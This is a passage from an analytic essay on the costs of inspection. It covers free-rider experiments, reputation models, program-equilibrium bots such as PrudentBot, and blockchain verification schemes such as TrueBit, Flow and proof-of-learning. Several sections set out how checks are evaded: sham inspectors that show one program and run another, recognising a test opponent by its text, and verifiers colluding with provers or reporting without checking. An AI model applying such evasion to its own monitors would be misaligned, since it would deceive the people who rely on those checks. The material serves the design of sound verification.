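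Players seem to have bought fewer inspections when they expected to find less. They bought more after periods of unequal contributions, when a group is likely to contain a free rider. Yet they cut inspections more slowly than punishment, perhaps because they thought that visible monitoring still deterred free riders.

In the last period, purchases rose almost 0.2 steps above the trend. Nicklisch and colleagues think players expected others to stop contributing at the end. Punishing in the last period cannot improve anyone's later behaviour, so hope of future gain doesn't explain why players wanted to know who had stopped. In the public groups, a purchase could still deter free riding in that same period.

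Some groups reached full contribution, but free riding never disappeared from the experiment as a whole. The results therefore provide little evidence about how long people would keep paying to observe one another once there was no free riding left to find.

### When only detected free riders can be punished

Players in Hamburg who bought nothing still got a signal that was right half the time, and they could punish based on it. In *Peers or Police?*, by contrast, DeAngelo and Gee (2018) let their 272 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst punish only people whose contributions they had detected. The students played in fixed groups of four for ten periods. Each period, a player had five tokens, each worth $2 if kept or $1 to every member if put into the pool. Each player then got another dollar to keep or spend on detection. A detector had a two-in-three chance of catching a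 player who had held anything back, while full contributors always showed up as full contributors.

Under peer detection, each player could pay to observe one assigned neighbour. Under group detection, all four members had to pledge their dollar, and everyone then saw whatever was detected. If anyone refused, the others got their pledges back and nobody saw anything. In a second set of groups, detection was automatic, as in most punishment experiments. The table averages over two rules about whom players could punish.

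| | Members detected per group | Contribution (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Peer detection, automatic** | 2.5 | 2.65 |
| **Peer detection, by choice** | 0.92 | 2.68 |
| **Group detection, automatic** | 2.4 | 2.74 |
| **Group detection, by choice** | 0.02 | 1.72 |

Under peer detection, players paid the dollar 26% of the time. That is close to the share who bought at the high price in Hamburg, where full accuracy cost a similar fraction of a player's money. Under group detection, 34% pledged, but all four members of a group did so only once in 160 opportunities.

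Without group detection, contributions were 35% lower than with peer detection by choice (p = 0.006). Peer detection worked about as well when only a quarter of players paid for it as when everyone had it, possibly because players punished the few they caught about twice as hard. *How to Organize Monitoring and Punishment* (Goeschl, Haberl and Soldà, 2023) describes the same pattern in the version of the study published in 2020.

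Low contributors were less willing than others to pledge to group detection, which might have exposed them. Under peer detection, they were about as willing to pay as high contributors, because paying exposed only their neighbour.

DeAngelo and Gee deliberately prevented players from free riding on someone else's detection. Nobody else could observe a player's assigned neighbour, and group detection required everyone to pledge. The three quarters of players who refused to pay for peer detection therefore weren't relying on someone else to do it. Many people apparently won't pay a dollar to catch a free rider, even if nobody else can.

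A pilot with about 50 people comes closer to testing whether players leave detection to others. When group detection needed all four members to pledge, 27% of players pledged, compared with only 14% when three pledges were enough and one member could benefit without pledging. Free riding would produce this difference, but with so few people it is significant only at the 12% level.

Detection didn't raise these groups' earnings. Players earned an average of between $13.34 and $13.97 per period with automatic detection, and between $14.41 and $14.91 when they could choose whether to pay for it. Most of the gap came from the dollar that players kept when they didn't pay for detection. Automatic group detection raised contributions, but punishment used up much of the gain.

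### When one payment is enough

Goeschl and colleagues ran an online experiment in which a single payment could protect a whole group. The 932 participants played five rounds in groups of four. In some treatments, each player could keep an extra token or spend it to try to learn what the others had contributed. A player who spent it had a two-in-three chance of seeing each person's contribution. In the other treatments, everyone had to spend the token.

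They also varied who punished. Under one rule, each player who had paid for monitoring could take 2 tokens from anyone they had caught contributing less than 8 of their 10 tokens. Under another, anyone who contributed less than 8 automatically lost 6 tokens if at least one member of the group had paid for monitoring. A second payment did not increase this penalty, so anyone who expected somebody else to pay was better off keeping the token.

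Automatic punishment led to higher contributions and earnings than punishment by peers, whether monitoring was voluntary or compulsory. Players earned more under voluntary monitoring than under compulsory monitoring, which charged every member in every round.

Free riding on monitoring may do little harm in such a group because so few people have to pay. If each of four members paid 26% of the time, the rate among DeAngelo and Gee's students, and did so independently, at least one would pay in about 70% of rounds. The marketplace of twenty agents can withstand less free riding. Its inspectors don't punish for the whole group, so seven of them have to read code before cheating becomes unprofitable.

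### From students to programs

These experiments contradict the prediction that nobody will pay for a third-order public good. At the low price in Hamburg, more than half of players typically paid to observe others, even though the information couldn't protect their own contributions. But they don't show that people pay enough. Demand fell by about half when the price rose from 2% to 9% of a player's money, and group detection almost never got the unanimous support it needed.

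An inspecting program can avoid being cheated in the same deal, which is a reason to pay that the students lacked. In this respect, the experiments probably understate how much inspection to expect while defectors are common.

These experiments may overstate how much programs would inspect one another when defectors are rare. Inspectors then lose more than they gain, and only something like the students' dislike of punishing the wrong person could keep them inspecting. A program has no such dislike unless its owner builds it in or the program learns it from human examples, and none of these experiments tested programs. Even a program with this dislike might not last. The Hamburg students who paid for more accurate observation tended to earn less than the rest of their group, but they stayed in the game for all 20 periods. Under the replicator dynamics, programs in their position would shrink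 as a share of the population relative to those that left the monitoring to others.

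## Withholding cooperation from those who do not inspect

Players who leave inspection to others do well because inspectors treat them like everyone else. If inspectors refused to cooperate with players that don't inspect, those players could lose more than the k they save by not inspecting. Pool punishers do something similar when they fine people who haven't paid into the fund. But refusing to cooperate requires no fund, and in some games it benefits the player who refuses.

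### Paying for reputations

Refusals of this kind are common in models of indirect reciprocity, in which people help strangers who have a good reputation and receive help for the same reason. Somebody has to watch what people do and keep records. In 2013, Suzuki and Kimura showed that this cooperation easily breaks down if keeping records reduces a player's payoff and players can leave it to others.

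Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016) model free riding on moral assessment in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*. In each round of their game, a donor can give up c to provide a recipient with a larger benefit, b. A shared assessment system then labels the donor good or bad. Discriminators help only good recipients. Some discriminators contribute k per round to support the system, while evaders use the same labels without contributing. Since the two types treat others identically, they have equally good reputations and receive equal help. An evader therefore always earns exactly k more than a contributor. The contributors die out, the assessment system disappears, and cooperation collapses.

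An evader saves k but still avoids the defectors because the labels are public, whereas an unconditional cooperator does not avoid them. An increase in defectors therefore doesn't bring back the payers, although it can bring back inspectors.

As a remedy, Sasaki and colleagues propose collecting the fee before each round, like an automatic utility payment, and giving everyone a second label, "nice" if they paid and "nasty" if they didn't. Discriminators of both types then help only recipients who are good and nice, and refusing anyone else doesn't harm the donor's reputation.

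To see when this works, suppose that everyone pays and that a donor who means to help fails with probability e. Let g be the share of people with a good label. A donor meets a good recipient with probability g and stays good if the help succeeds, which has probability 1 − e. With probability 1 − g the recipient is bad, and the donor stays good by refusing. So g = (1 − e)g + (1 − g), which gives g = 1/(1 + e). On average, a payer then gains (1 − e)(b − c)/(1 + e) per round from giving and receiving help, and gives up k. A lone defector gets no help and earns 0, and a lone evader or unconditional cooperator does no better. Payers can therefore keep all three out if

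(1 − e)(b − c)/(1 + e) > k.

With b = 1.5, c = 1, e = 0.01 and k = 0.3, the left side is 0.99 × 0.5/1.01, or about 0.49, so the condition holds and a payer earns about 0.19 per round. The condition would still hold if nearly a quarter of all attempts to help failed. The Prisoner's Dilemma used so far corresponds to b = 3 and c = 1, so at the same error rate the condition would hold for any k below about 1.96.

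For the same example, Sasaki and colleagues calculate that about 61.5% of all starting mixtures of the four types end with everybody paying. In the rest, the payers disappear and nobody helps anybody. The figure is fairly high partly because evaders also refuse to help each other. A single payer among evaders would receive help from all of them, while they received none. A single payer probably could not support an assessment system, but in the equations the labels work however few people pay. When payers face only defectors, the payoffs imply that payers must make up about three fifths of the population before they start to gain.

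### When refusing saves money

*Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) had already made help depend on an earlier contribution. In its model, members of a group first decide whether to contribute to a joint project, at a net loss of C. In each later period one member needs help, and every other member can give up c to provide that member with a benefit b. Members who follow the Shunner strategy contribute and then help only those in good standing. Anyone who didn't contribute stays in bad standing for life.

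Refusing to help saves a Shunner the cost of helping, c. Shunners therefore do better than members who contribute and help everybody, provided that someone is in bad standing. When everybody contributes, members lose good standing only by accidentally failing to help, and they regain it the next time they help. These mistakes make the Shunner strategy more stable, whereas they undermine costly punishment because they reduce punishers' payoffs.

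In one of their examples, groups of 100 stay together for 20 periods on average, C is 5, b is 2, c is 1 and 5% of attempts to help fail. By their formula, taking part in the mutual help is then worth about 17.9, far more than the 5 needed to join. The formula doesn't include the project's value to the group, so shunning can sustain even a harmful project. Presumably it can also sustain a rule that everyone must inspect, long after inspection has stopped being useful.

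Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model leaves out people who contribute to the project but then accept help without giving any. He used a simplified version to show that cooperation breaks down once they appear. Panchanathan and Boyd replied in the same journal. Their original rules offer some protection, because a contributor who refuses to help someone in good standing also loses good standing. With the numbers above, such a person could expect only about 1.9 in help before everyone stopped helping, which doesn't make up for the contribution of 5. This calculation depends on every member knowing what every other member has done, and Panchanathan and Boyd assume that they all know this without spending anything to find out. Their model removes the problem of who will refuse the free riders but doesn't address who will spend resources to identify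 them.

The records don't have to be complete. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) considers a system that misses some actions and leaves those donors' labels unchanged. If it sees one action in ten, labels last ten times as long on average. A good label is then worth ten times as much, which exactly offsets the smaller chance that any one action affects it, so the conditions for cooperation don't change. Observation takes no effort in the model, but the result suggests that a system could watch far fewer actions, with far less effort, without weakening anyone's incentive to cooperate.

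Cooperation suffers if people often can't find out a recipient's label. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, Kim and Murase's payoffs imply that people must know the label more than two thirds of the time, unless they also punish bad recipients. Volunteers may not pass along enough of this information. Participants in *Information exchange in laboratory markets* shared less information when sharing cost more and when they were competing with one another.

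### PrudentBot

An agent that reads its partner's code doesn't need a public list of reputations. An agent that reads nothing can't use the results of inspection, so it can't do what the evading discriminators do. The free riders are the unconditional cooperators. An agent that reads code can recognise them even when there are no defectors, by working out what its partner would do if it met a defector.

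Barasz and colleagues designed a program, PrudentBot, that withholds cooperation from players that do not inspect. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its partner will cooperate with it and that its partner would defect on DefectBot. FairBot, the version of DupocBot without a length limit, meets both conditions, so the two cooperate. CooperateBot meets only the first, so PrudentBot defects on it and gets 3, while CooperateBot gets −1.

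The second proof needs stronger axioms than the first. FairBot defects on DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Showing that no such proof exists requires ruling out a contradiction in FairBot's axioms, since a contradiction would make everything provable. No consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds an axiom stating that the original system is consistent. With this axiom, it also cooperates with its own copy, which follows from Löb's theorem as it does for two copies of FairBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* generalises the design and finds that different versions of PrudentBot also cooperate with each other.

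Some programs, like FairBot, decide by proving things about behaviour. Barasz and colleagues prove that such a program can cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot only if it considers how its partner would treat a third program. Suppose it looks only at how its partner treats the program itself. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, and so does CooperateBot. The program cannot tell the two apart, so if it cooperates with one it must cooperate with the other.

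### Strict and tolerant inspectors

A strict inspector, such as PrudentBot, inspects its partners and cooperates only with those that would themselves refuse to cooperate with a defector. The table shows the payoff to each row's strategy against each partner, assuming that inspection, whether strict or tolerant, reduces the inspector's payoff by k. The payoffs follow from the game, but the calculations based on them here are not published results.

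| | Strict inspector | Tolerant inspector | Unconditional cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict inspector** | 2 − k | 2 − k | 3 − k | −k |
| **Tolerant inspector** | 2 − k | 2 − k | 2 − k | −k |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| **Defector** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Among strict inspectors, an unconditional cooperator gets −1 per deal while the inspectors get 2 − k, so it can't spread. If a share t of the inspectors is tolerant, a rare unconditional cooperator gets 2 from these and −1 from the rest, an average of 3t − 1. This exceeds 2 − k only if t is greater than 1 − k/3. With k = 0.1, unconditional cooperators can invade only if more than about 97% of the inspectors are tolerant, so just over 3% need to be strict to keep them out.

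In the marketplace of twenty agents with k = 0.1, the agents that read nothing would lose their advantage if just one of the six readers turned strict. Each of these fourteen agents would then average 1.84 per deal, less than the 1.9 that each of the five tolerant readers gets. The strict reader would average 2.64, because it takes 3 from each of the fourteen.

A strict inspector gets 1 more than a tolerant one from each unconditional cooperator and the same from every other partner. Strict inspectors therefore gain on tolerant ones as long as any unconditional cooperators remain. Suppose a population starts with 98% tolerant inspectors, 1% strict inspectors and 1% unconditional cooperators, again with k = 0.1. Under the replicator dynamics, the unconditional cooperators first grow to about 6%, because there are too few strict inspectors to stop them. But strict inspectors grow at their expense,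 and by the time the unconditional cooperators have died out, nearly 9% of the population is strict.

After that, strict and tolerant inspectors earn the same, and only chance changes their shares. Tolerance can spread until the next unconditional cooperators arrive, which restores strictness unless the last strict inspector has already disappeared. Sasaki and colleagues mention the same weakness in their own remedy. Discriminators who pay the fee but still help good recipients who haven't paid can spread by neutral drift. The team's preliminary results suggest that occasional errors would put the stricter type ahead.

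Strict inspectors also become established more easily than Shunners. Panchanathan and Boyd found that a few Shunners can't invade a population that practises mutual help but ignores contributions to the project. The Shunners refuse to help the others, who regard this as misconduct and stop helping them. Tolerant inspectors don't react this way, because they look only at how a partner will treat them.

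### Requiring less inspection

If strict inspectors drive out everyone else, every agent inspects in every deal and averages 1.9 when k is 0.1. That is much better than universal defection, but about a third as much inspection would be enough to deter defectors.

Strict inspectors could accept partners that inspect only some of the time. Suppose every program reads its partner's code in a random 35% of its deals and cooperates without looking in the rest. When it reads, it cooperates only with programs that follow the same rule. Each reading lowers its payoff by k = 0.1, so its average payoff is 2 − 0.35k, or 1.965. A defector would get 3 in 65% of its deals and nothing in the others, an average of 1.95. An unconditional cooperator would average only 0.95, because it would lose 1 whenever a partner inspected it. Each program therefore does better by inspecting at random, which isn't the case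 if inspectors accept partners that never inspect.

### What the stricter test costs

The analysis so far has treated strict inspection as taking no more effort than tolerant inspection. But a strict inspector has to answer two questions about its partner instead of one. A language model can read the same code to answer both, so the second question may add little work, but it could add an enormous amount for a program that searches for proofs.

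Duclaux and colleagues built a version of PrudentBot that searches for both proofs within one length limit. To establish that DupocBot would defect against DefectBot, this version must prove that DupocBot's search fails. One can always prove that a limited search fails, but nobody knows whether this proof fits within the length limit. If it doesn't, PrudentBot defects against all fourteen programs in the comparison, including a copy of itself, and seven of them cooperate with it anyway. If it does, PrudentBot cooperates with four, including DupocBot and itself. A longer limit for the second search should help, but searching further raises k.

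Let m be the additional cost of being strict. A strict inspector earns more than a tolerant one only if unconditional cooperators make up a fraction of the population greater than m. When they are rarer, tolerant inspectors can free-ride on strict ones by leaving them to refuse cooperation, just as unconditional cooperators free-ride on inspectors by leaving them to inspect.

The problem is milder this time. All three types earn the same when strict inspectors make up k/3 of the population, unconditional cooperators m, and tolerant inspectors the rest. With k = 0.1 and m = 0.02, those shares are 3.3%, 2% and 94.7%, so about 98% of the population inspects and defectors have almost no one to cheat. This mixture is also unstable. The population circles around it, and a small deviation grows by about 10% each cycle, compared with 140% in the earlier mixture of inspectors, unconditional cooperators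 and defectors. The slower growth would leave more time to notice the swings and intervene before unconditional cooperators became common enough to attract defectors.

### Sham inspectors

If inspectors reward their partners for inspecting, free riders have a reason to look as if they inspect. A program that cooperates with PrudentBot and defects on DefectBot must get some information about its partner, but it doesn't need much. The library of Duclaux and colleagues contains programs that recognise one particular opponent by its text, defect on it, and cooperate with everyone else. A program that did this to DefectBot would pass both of PrudentBot's tests with a single text comparison. A defector could still exploit it by running DefectBot's code with a comment added.

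Strict inspectors could make this harder by testing each partner against a new defector written for that test. The partner would then need a way to recognise defectors it had never seen, which is close to real inspection. The tester would have to write each new defector and keep it secret until the test.

A free rider could also show its partners code that inspects while running code that doesn't. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the partner sees, the only equilibrium outcomes (leaving aside random strategies) are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Strictness therefore works only if an agent can read its partner's code and verify that this code makes the decision.

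### Enforcement or predation

A strict inspector withholds cooperation from an unconditional cooperator, even though the cooperator has cheated nobody. The inspector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1, so their combined payoff falls from 4 to 2, before subtracting k. If cheats can see who inspects, they already target agents that don't, and strict inspectors then target the same agents.

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix what they considered a flaw in FairBot, not to protect inspection. FairBot gives up payoff by cooperating with programs that would cooperate regardless. To explain why exploiting such programs is acceptable, they imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect people. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, so it is technically an unconditional cooperator in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet nobody feels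 obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. They add that if someone cared about viruses as much as about healthy friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The example shows that not everything that fits the definition of an unconditional cooperator deserves cooperation. It doesn't show that exploiting trading agents is acceptable, because their owners bear the losses. Some owners may have skipped inspection to save k, but others may be new to the market or unable to afford inspection.

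Strict inspectors would seem fairer if they declined to deal with free riders, leaving both sides with 0. That would deter free riding almost as well. With k = 0.1, it would take 5% strict inspectors instead of 3.3% to keep unconditional cooperators out. But an inspector that declined would give up the 2 from a deal with a willing partner. It would earn less than a tolerant inspector whenever it met an unconditional cooperator, so its share would shrink just when it was needed. In the models of indirect reciprocity, refusing to help saves c, and the donor gives up nothing because help goes only one way. In a mutually beneficial trade, however, withholding cooperation benefits the inspector only if it takes the partner's goods and keeps its own, so the remedy sustains itself only as long as inspectors are willing to cheat.

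Other agents may not accept this as enforcement. If a record shows only who cooperated and who defected, a strict inspector looks like an ordinary cheat. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* notes that cooperation lasts only if reputations also reflect how the recipient behaved. Here the record would have to show that the victim didn't inspect. Even with full access to the code, agents may disagree about what a failure to inspect justifies. TitForTatBot, which survived in nearly every run of the eight-program population, defects on PrudentBot for exploiting CooperateBot, and PrudentBot defects on it too. A strict inspector like PrudentBot that joined one of those populations would get nothing from any TitForTatBot it met.

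Unconditional cooperators may also respond by defecting, which makes matters worse. Among strict inspectors, an agent that can't afford to inspect gets −1 per deal by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If its owner can neither pay k nor leave the market, the owner does best to make this otherwise harmless free rider defect.

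## Paying checkers who seldom find a fault

One can pay agents that inspect instead of penalising those that don't. The payment has to cover k even when the inspectors find nothing, and whoever pays has to know that they actually looked. Blockchain designers have worked on both problems for about ten years, because their systems rely on strangers' computers to check one another's work.

### Ethereum's unpaid checks

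A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers store and no central authority runs. Ethereum, one of the largest, also runs small programs called smart contracts, which can hold and move money. Until 2022, computers called miners maintained it. Each miner gathered pending transactions, ran the programs they called and bundled the results into a block. Miners then competed to solve a puzzle that took a lot of trial and error. The first to solve it added its block to the chain and earned a fixed reward plus fees from the transactions.

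Every other miner was then supposed to run all the transactions in the new block again. No authority confirmed the winner's results, so a false result would stay in the record unless other miners refused to build on it. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (Jain, Saxena and colleagues, 2016) explains that miners earned rewards for solving puzzles but nothing for checking. A miner that skipped a long check could start on the next puzzle while the others were still checking. Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch and two co-authors had described this head start in 2015 and called the resulting problem the verifier's dilemma. Checking is wasted effort as long as nobody cheats, but once miners stop checking, cheating becomes profitable.

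Skipping the check was also risky, because if a miner added its own block on top of an invalid one, the miners that did check would reject both and the first miner would lose its reward. Checking therefore protected the miner that did it, as inspection does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but this protection was worth little when invalid blocks were rare. A miner could then rely on others to check blocks and keep the record correct.

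In *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020), Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues estimated how much a miner could gain by not checking other miners' blocks. They timed about 324,000 real transactions on a desktop computer and used the results to simulate the network. At the block size Ethereum allowed in 2020, checking a block took 0.23 seconds on average, and a new block appeared about every 12 seconds. In the simulation, skipping the checks raised a miner's income by less than 2%.

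With blocks 16 times larger, each check took 3.18 seconds. A miner with 5% of the network's computing power earned 22% or 24% more by skipping the checks (the paper gives both figures), and one with 40% earned about 14% more. Large miners gain less because they produce more of the blocks and never have to check their own. These are worst-case figures, since the simulation filled every block with smart-contract transactions, which take the longest to check.

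In September 2022, Ethereum replaced mining with a system called proof of stake, in which the network chooses at random who proposes the next block from among participants who have put down a deposit. There is no longer a puzzle to start early, so the simulated gains don't apply to Ethereum today. Skipping checks still saves computing time. Alharby and colleagues also foresaw that a participant with only a short time to propose its block might miss its turn, and the reward, if its checks took too long.

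### The impossibility theorem

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* that rewards and fines can't fully solve the problem if verifiers report only "success" or "failure". In their model, a prover carries out a computation, honestly or not, and one or more verifiers choose whether to check it. Checking always costs something, and honest work always passes an honest check. Under these conditions, no payment rule has a pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody acts at random) where the prover and the verifiers are all honest.

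To prove this, suppose there were such an equilibrium, and consider one of the verifiers, Vera. Since the prover is honest, every check she makes ends in "success". If she reports "success" without checking, neither her report nor anyone else's behavior changes, so any payment rule must pay her the same amount. She saves the effort of checking and is therefore better off, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

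The size of the payments makes no difference. A huge fine for approving false results doesn't deter Vera, because there are no false results for her to approve. Comparing her report with those of other verifiers doesn't help either, because the verifiers all report success. For the same reason, Alice gained nothing by simulating Bobble's assistant if the assistant was certain to cooperate.

The theorem still allows equilibria in which some provers cheat. If a check costs 0.1 and catching a cheat earns a bonus of 5, checking is worthwhile when more than 2% of provers cheat. A bonus of 50 lowers this threshold to 0.2%, but no finite bonus lowers it to zero. opML, a 2024 system for verifying machine-learning results on a blockchain, has such an equilibrium, in which a small but constant share of provers cheat.

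To get honest checking when nobody is really cheating, a designer has to change one of the theorem's assumptions. The designer can plant faults in some of the items, require verifiers to report something they could learn only by checking, or make checks take so little effort that skipping them saves almost nothing.

### Planted faults

Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner proposed TrueBit in 2017 as a way to run long computations for Ethereum. It plants errors and rewards verifiers who find them, so verifiers have something to find even if every prover is honest.

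Suppose a check costs 0.1 and 1% of items contain a planted fault. A verifier has to check 100 items on average to find one, which costs 10, so the reward per find must exceed 10. If 5% of items contain a fault, a reward of just over 2 is enough. The total expense is the same, because the verifier has to receive at least 0.1 per item on average either way. But rarer faults make the verifier's income less regular. At 1%, a verifier that checks 100 items has a 37% chance of finding nothing. If it also misses one fault in five at that rate, the reward has to exceed 12.5.

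Alharby and colleagues simulated a version for Ethereum in which a special miner produced only invalid blocks. The table shows how much income a miner with 10% of the network's computing power gained or lost by skipping the checks.

| | Blocks of 2020 size | Blocks 16 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| **No invalid blocks** | up by less than 2% | up by about 22% |
| **4% of blocks deliberately invalid** | down by about 5% | up by 13.6% |

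When blocks were small, planting invalid ones made checking more profitable than skipping it. Large blocks took about 14 times as long to check, and the same share of invalid blocks was no longer enough to make checking more profitable. Alharby and colleagues expected reluctance to use the method in Ethereum, since honest miners would have to spend time checking and rejecting the planted blocks.

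Planted faults must also be as hard to find as real ones. A fault that spoils an entire computation shows up in any part of it, so a verifier can collect the reward by checking only a small part. And if the person who plants the faults tells a friend where they are, the friend can collect the rewards without checking anything.

False alarms need a penalty as well. With a reward of 12 and faults in 1% of items, a verifier that reported a fault in every item would earn an average of 0.12 per item without inspecting any. A fine of 0.13 per false report would make this unprofitable, but someone would then have to decide which reports are false.

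Jain and colleagues describe a way to settle such disputes with little computation. Suppose a prover claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers and a challenger says that one entry is wrong. Each entry is a sum of many products, so the challenger publishes the running total after each step. The prover must then point to a step where the challenger made a mistake. The network checks only that step, which takes one multiplication and one addition, and the loser forfeits a deposit.

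This means that judging a dispute takes little work, but somebody must first find the error. Jain and colleagues assume that at least one participant can and will check each solution, or that enough participants will each check a share. If errors are very rare, the forfeited deposits may not pay for the checking, so the procedure works best together with planted faults.

### Several finders of the same fault

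A blockchain normally needs more than one verifier for each item, in case one is careless or dishonest. The reward for finding a planted fault then has to depend on how many verifiers find it.

Suppose again that a check costs 0.1, that 1% of items contain a fault and that the reward is 12. If five verifiers check every item and share the reward, each gets 2.4 per fault, or 0.024 per item, far less than the check costs. Verifiers would drop out until only one was left. The shared reward would have to exceed 50 to keep all five. Paying only the first verifier to report a fault has the same effect on average if all five are equally fast. If they aren't, the slower ones have even less reason to stay.

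Paying every finder the full 12 keeps all five checking and costs the system up to 60 per fault. But one owner could then register as five verifiers, check each item once and collect all five rewards, so the system would pay five times for one check. If the finders shared one reward instead, the owner would earn no more from five names than from one when nobody else checked. When others did check, extra names would still bring the owner a larger share.

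### Showing that the check took place

Another option is to require verifiers to show that they did the work. A signed statement isn't enough, since a verifier can sign without checking. A copy of the correct result isn't enough either, because the prover has already published it.

Hentschel, Zamski and colleagues (2019), in *Flow*, solve this with what they call specialized proofs of confidential knowledge. In their blockchain design, a few powerful computers run the transactions and many smaller ones check them. The evidence comes from the intermediate steps of the computation, for example a fingerprint of the processor's internal state after every step. The easiest way to get this fingerprint is to run the whole computation, even for someone who already knows the final result.

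The verifier mustn't publish the fingerprint, or others would copy it. Instead, it uses the fingerprint to generate a matching private and public key. It signs its name with the private key, then publishes the signature and the public key. Anyone can see that the prover and the verifier arrived at the same public key, so both must have known the fingerprint. Another verifier can't reuse the signature, because it contains the first verifier's name, and can't make a new one without the private key.

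This changes the theorem's assumption about reports, because a verifier now has to submit something it doesn't know before checking. The system can refuse to pay a verifier that submits nothing valid, even if no prover ever cheats.

The method also lets verifiers share the work without relying on one another's promises. Hentschel and colleagues consider a system with 1,000 verifiers and blocks divided into 1,000 parts. Each verifier checks 42 parts, drawn at random in a way that others can verify afterwards, so each part gets about 42 checks. If two thirds of the verifiers are honest, the chance that a false result gets through is less than one in a billion.

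Hentschel and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs don't protect against active collusion. If the prover gives a verifier the fingerprint, the verifier can produce a valid proof without checking anything. A prover that made an error on purpose would have good reason to share it. The design stops lazy verifiers from copying, but it still needs enough independent verifiers to catch collusion.

Attention challenges, an idea of the computer scientist Edward Felten, also test whether verifiers are doing their work. Occasionally a verifier must give a response that it can work out only by doing the computation, or lose part of its deposit. If a challenge comes with 1% of items and a check costs 0.1, the loss must exceed 10, just as the reward for a planted fault had to. The system doesn't need to plant false results or pay a reward each time. But a verifier must put down a deposit large enough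 to cover the loss and still earn enough overall to want the job. It can also avoid the work by getting the answer from a friend who has done the computation.

### Comparing verifiers' reports

Planted faults and evidence of work are mainly meant to counter lazy verifiers. A malicious verifier may do the check and then lie about the result. In a system without a trusted authority, nobody can look up who is right, and a second set of verifiers appointed to judge the first would also need checking.

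*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proposes using peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports compare with others' reports on the same item. Economists developed it for questions where the truth is unavailable or impractical to find out, such as how good an essay is. The theorem implies that peer prediction can't work here if honest verifiers all say "success" every time, so the scheme adds planted marks, or flags, which verifiers can find only by checking.

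In a simplified example, which does not use the paper's own payment rule, two verifiers receive the same items, 20% of items contain a flag, and a check costs 0.1. Each verifier gets 1 if both report a flag, loses 1 if only one does, and gets nothing if neither does. The table shows what one verifier earns per item on average if the other is honest.

| | Average payment | After the cost of checking |
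|---|---|---|
| **Checks and reports honestly** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Reports "no flag" every time without checking** | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| **Reports "flag" every time without checking** | −0.6 | −0.6 |

If one verifier checks honestly, honest checking is the other's only profitable choice, even though no cheat has appeared and nobody has looked up the right answer. But if both report a flag for every item, each gets 1 per item without doing any work, ten times what honesty earns. Neither would gain by being the only one to return to honest reports. Someone who knew that only a fifth of the items contained flags would notice the false reports, but the verifiers would then have to trust that person.

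The guarantees in *It Takes Two*, including that a verifier can't expect to profit without checking, likewise assume that the other verifiers are honest. Zhao and colleagues extend these guarantees to cases where a limited number collude, and find that moderate payments with a wide gap between honest and dishonest earnings are the most robust. Very large fines make the system more fragile, because a few malicious verifiers can then cause honest ones heavy losses by disagreeing with them.

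Older peer-prediction schemes work poorly when cheats are rare. One common type bases payments on the logarithm of a report's probability, so payments become extremely large as the chance of cheating approaches zero. Another pays a verifier the same whether it reports honestly or reverses every report, because both sets of reports contain the same information.

### Checking machine-learning work

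The verifier's dilemma is worse in machine learning than in simple payments, because the obvious way to check that someone trained a model properly is to train it again. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* avoids most of this work by combining planted flags with a comparison of reports.

In the paper's experiments, the prover trains a model in 1,000 stages and publishes a digital fingerprint of it after each stage. The random numbers for the training come from the blockchain, so anyone who repeats a stage should get the same result. Five verifiers then pick 50 stages at random and repeat only those. An earlier scheme tolerated small differences between the prover's result and the verifier's, and other researchers found ways to cheat within that tolerance.

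The prover must train a fifth of the stages, called flags, with one of two alternative sets of random numbers. Flags don't harm the model, whereas a deliberate error in one stage would affect all the later ones. The prover commits to a secret list of flags beforehand, and the verifiers submit sealed reports so that none can copy another. Every verifier that correctly identifies a flag gets a reward, and any report that the panel rejects brings a fine twice as large. There are two kinds of flag because, with only one, a verifier could report a flag whenever a stage failed the normal check, without finding out whether it was a flag or a fraud.

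If repeating a stage costs 0.1, the paper's rule sets the reward for each flag above 1.1. An honest verifier then earns about 0.1 per stage, while one that calls every stage normal without checking loses 0.44. Unlike ordinary inspection, this arrangement works best when cheats are rare. By the paper's formula, verifiers will reliably check only if fewer than about 3% of provers cheat, because a false stage can make honest verifiers disagree and be fined.

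The experiments used two small image-recognition tasks. Each verifier needed 6.1% of the training time to check its 50 stages, so five verifiers together needed about 30%. That is far less than repeating the whole training five times, but the paper's headline figure of a tenth or less applies only to a single verifier. Verifiers also have to download the model as it was before and after each stage, which becomes difficult with very large models.

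Collusion makes the checks much weaker. A prover that hasn't trained a stage can list it as a flag and hope that the verifiers guess the same kind. At least three of the five must agree with the prover, which happens half the time if all are honest, so the chance of catching a false stage that the panel checks is 1/2. It falls to 5/16 if one verifier colludes with the prover, to 1/8 if two do, and to zero if three do. The panel would have to check 60% more stages to make up for one colluder and 300% more to make up for two.

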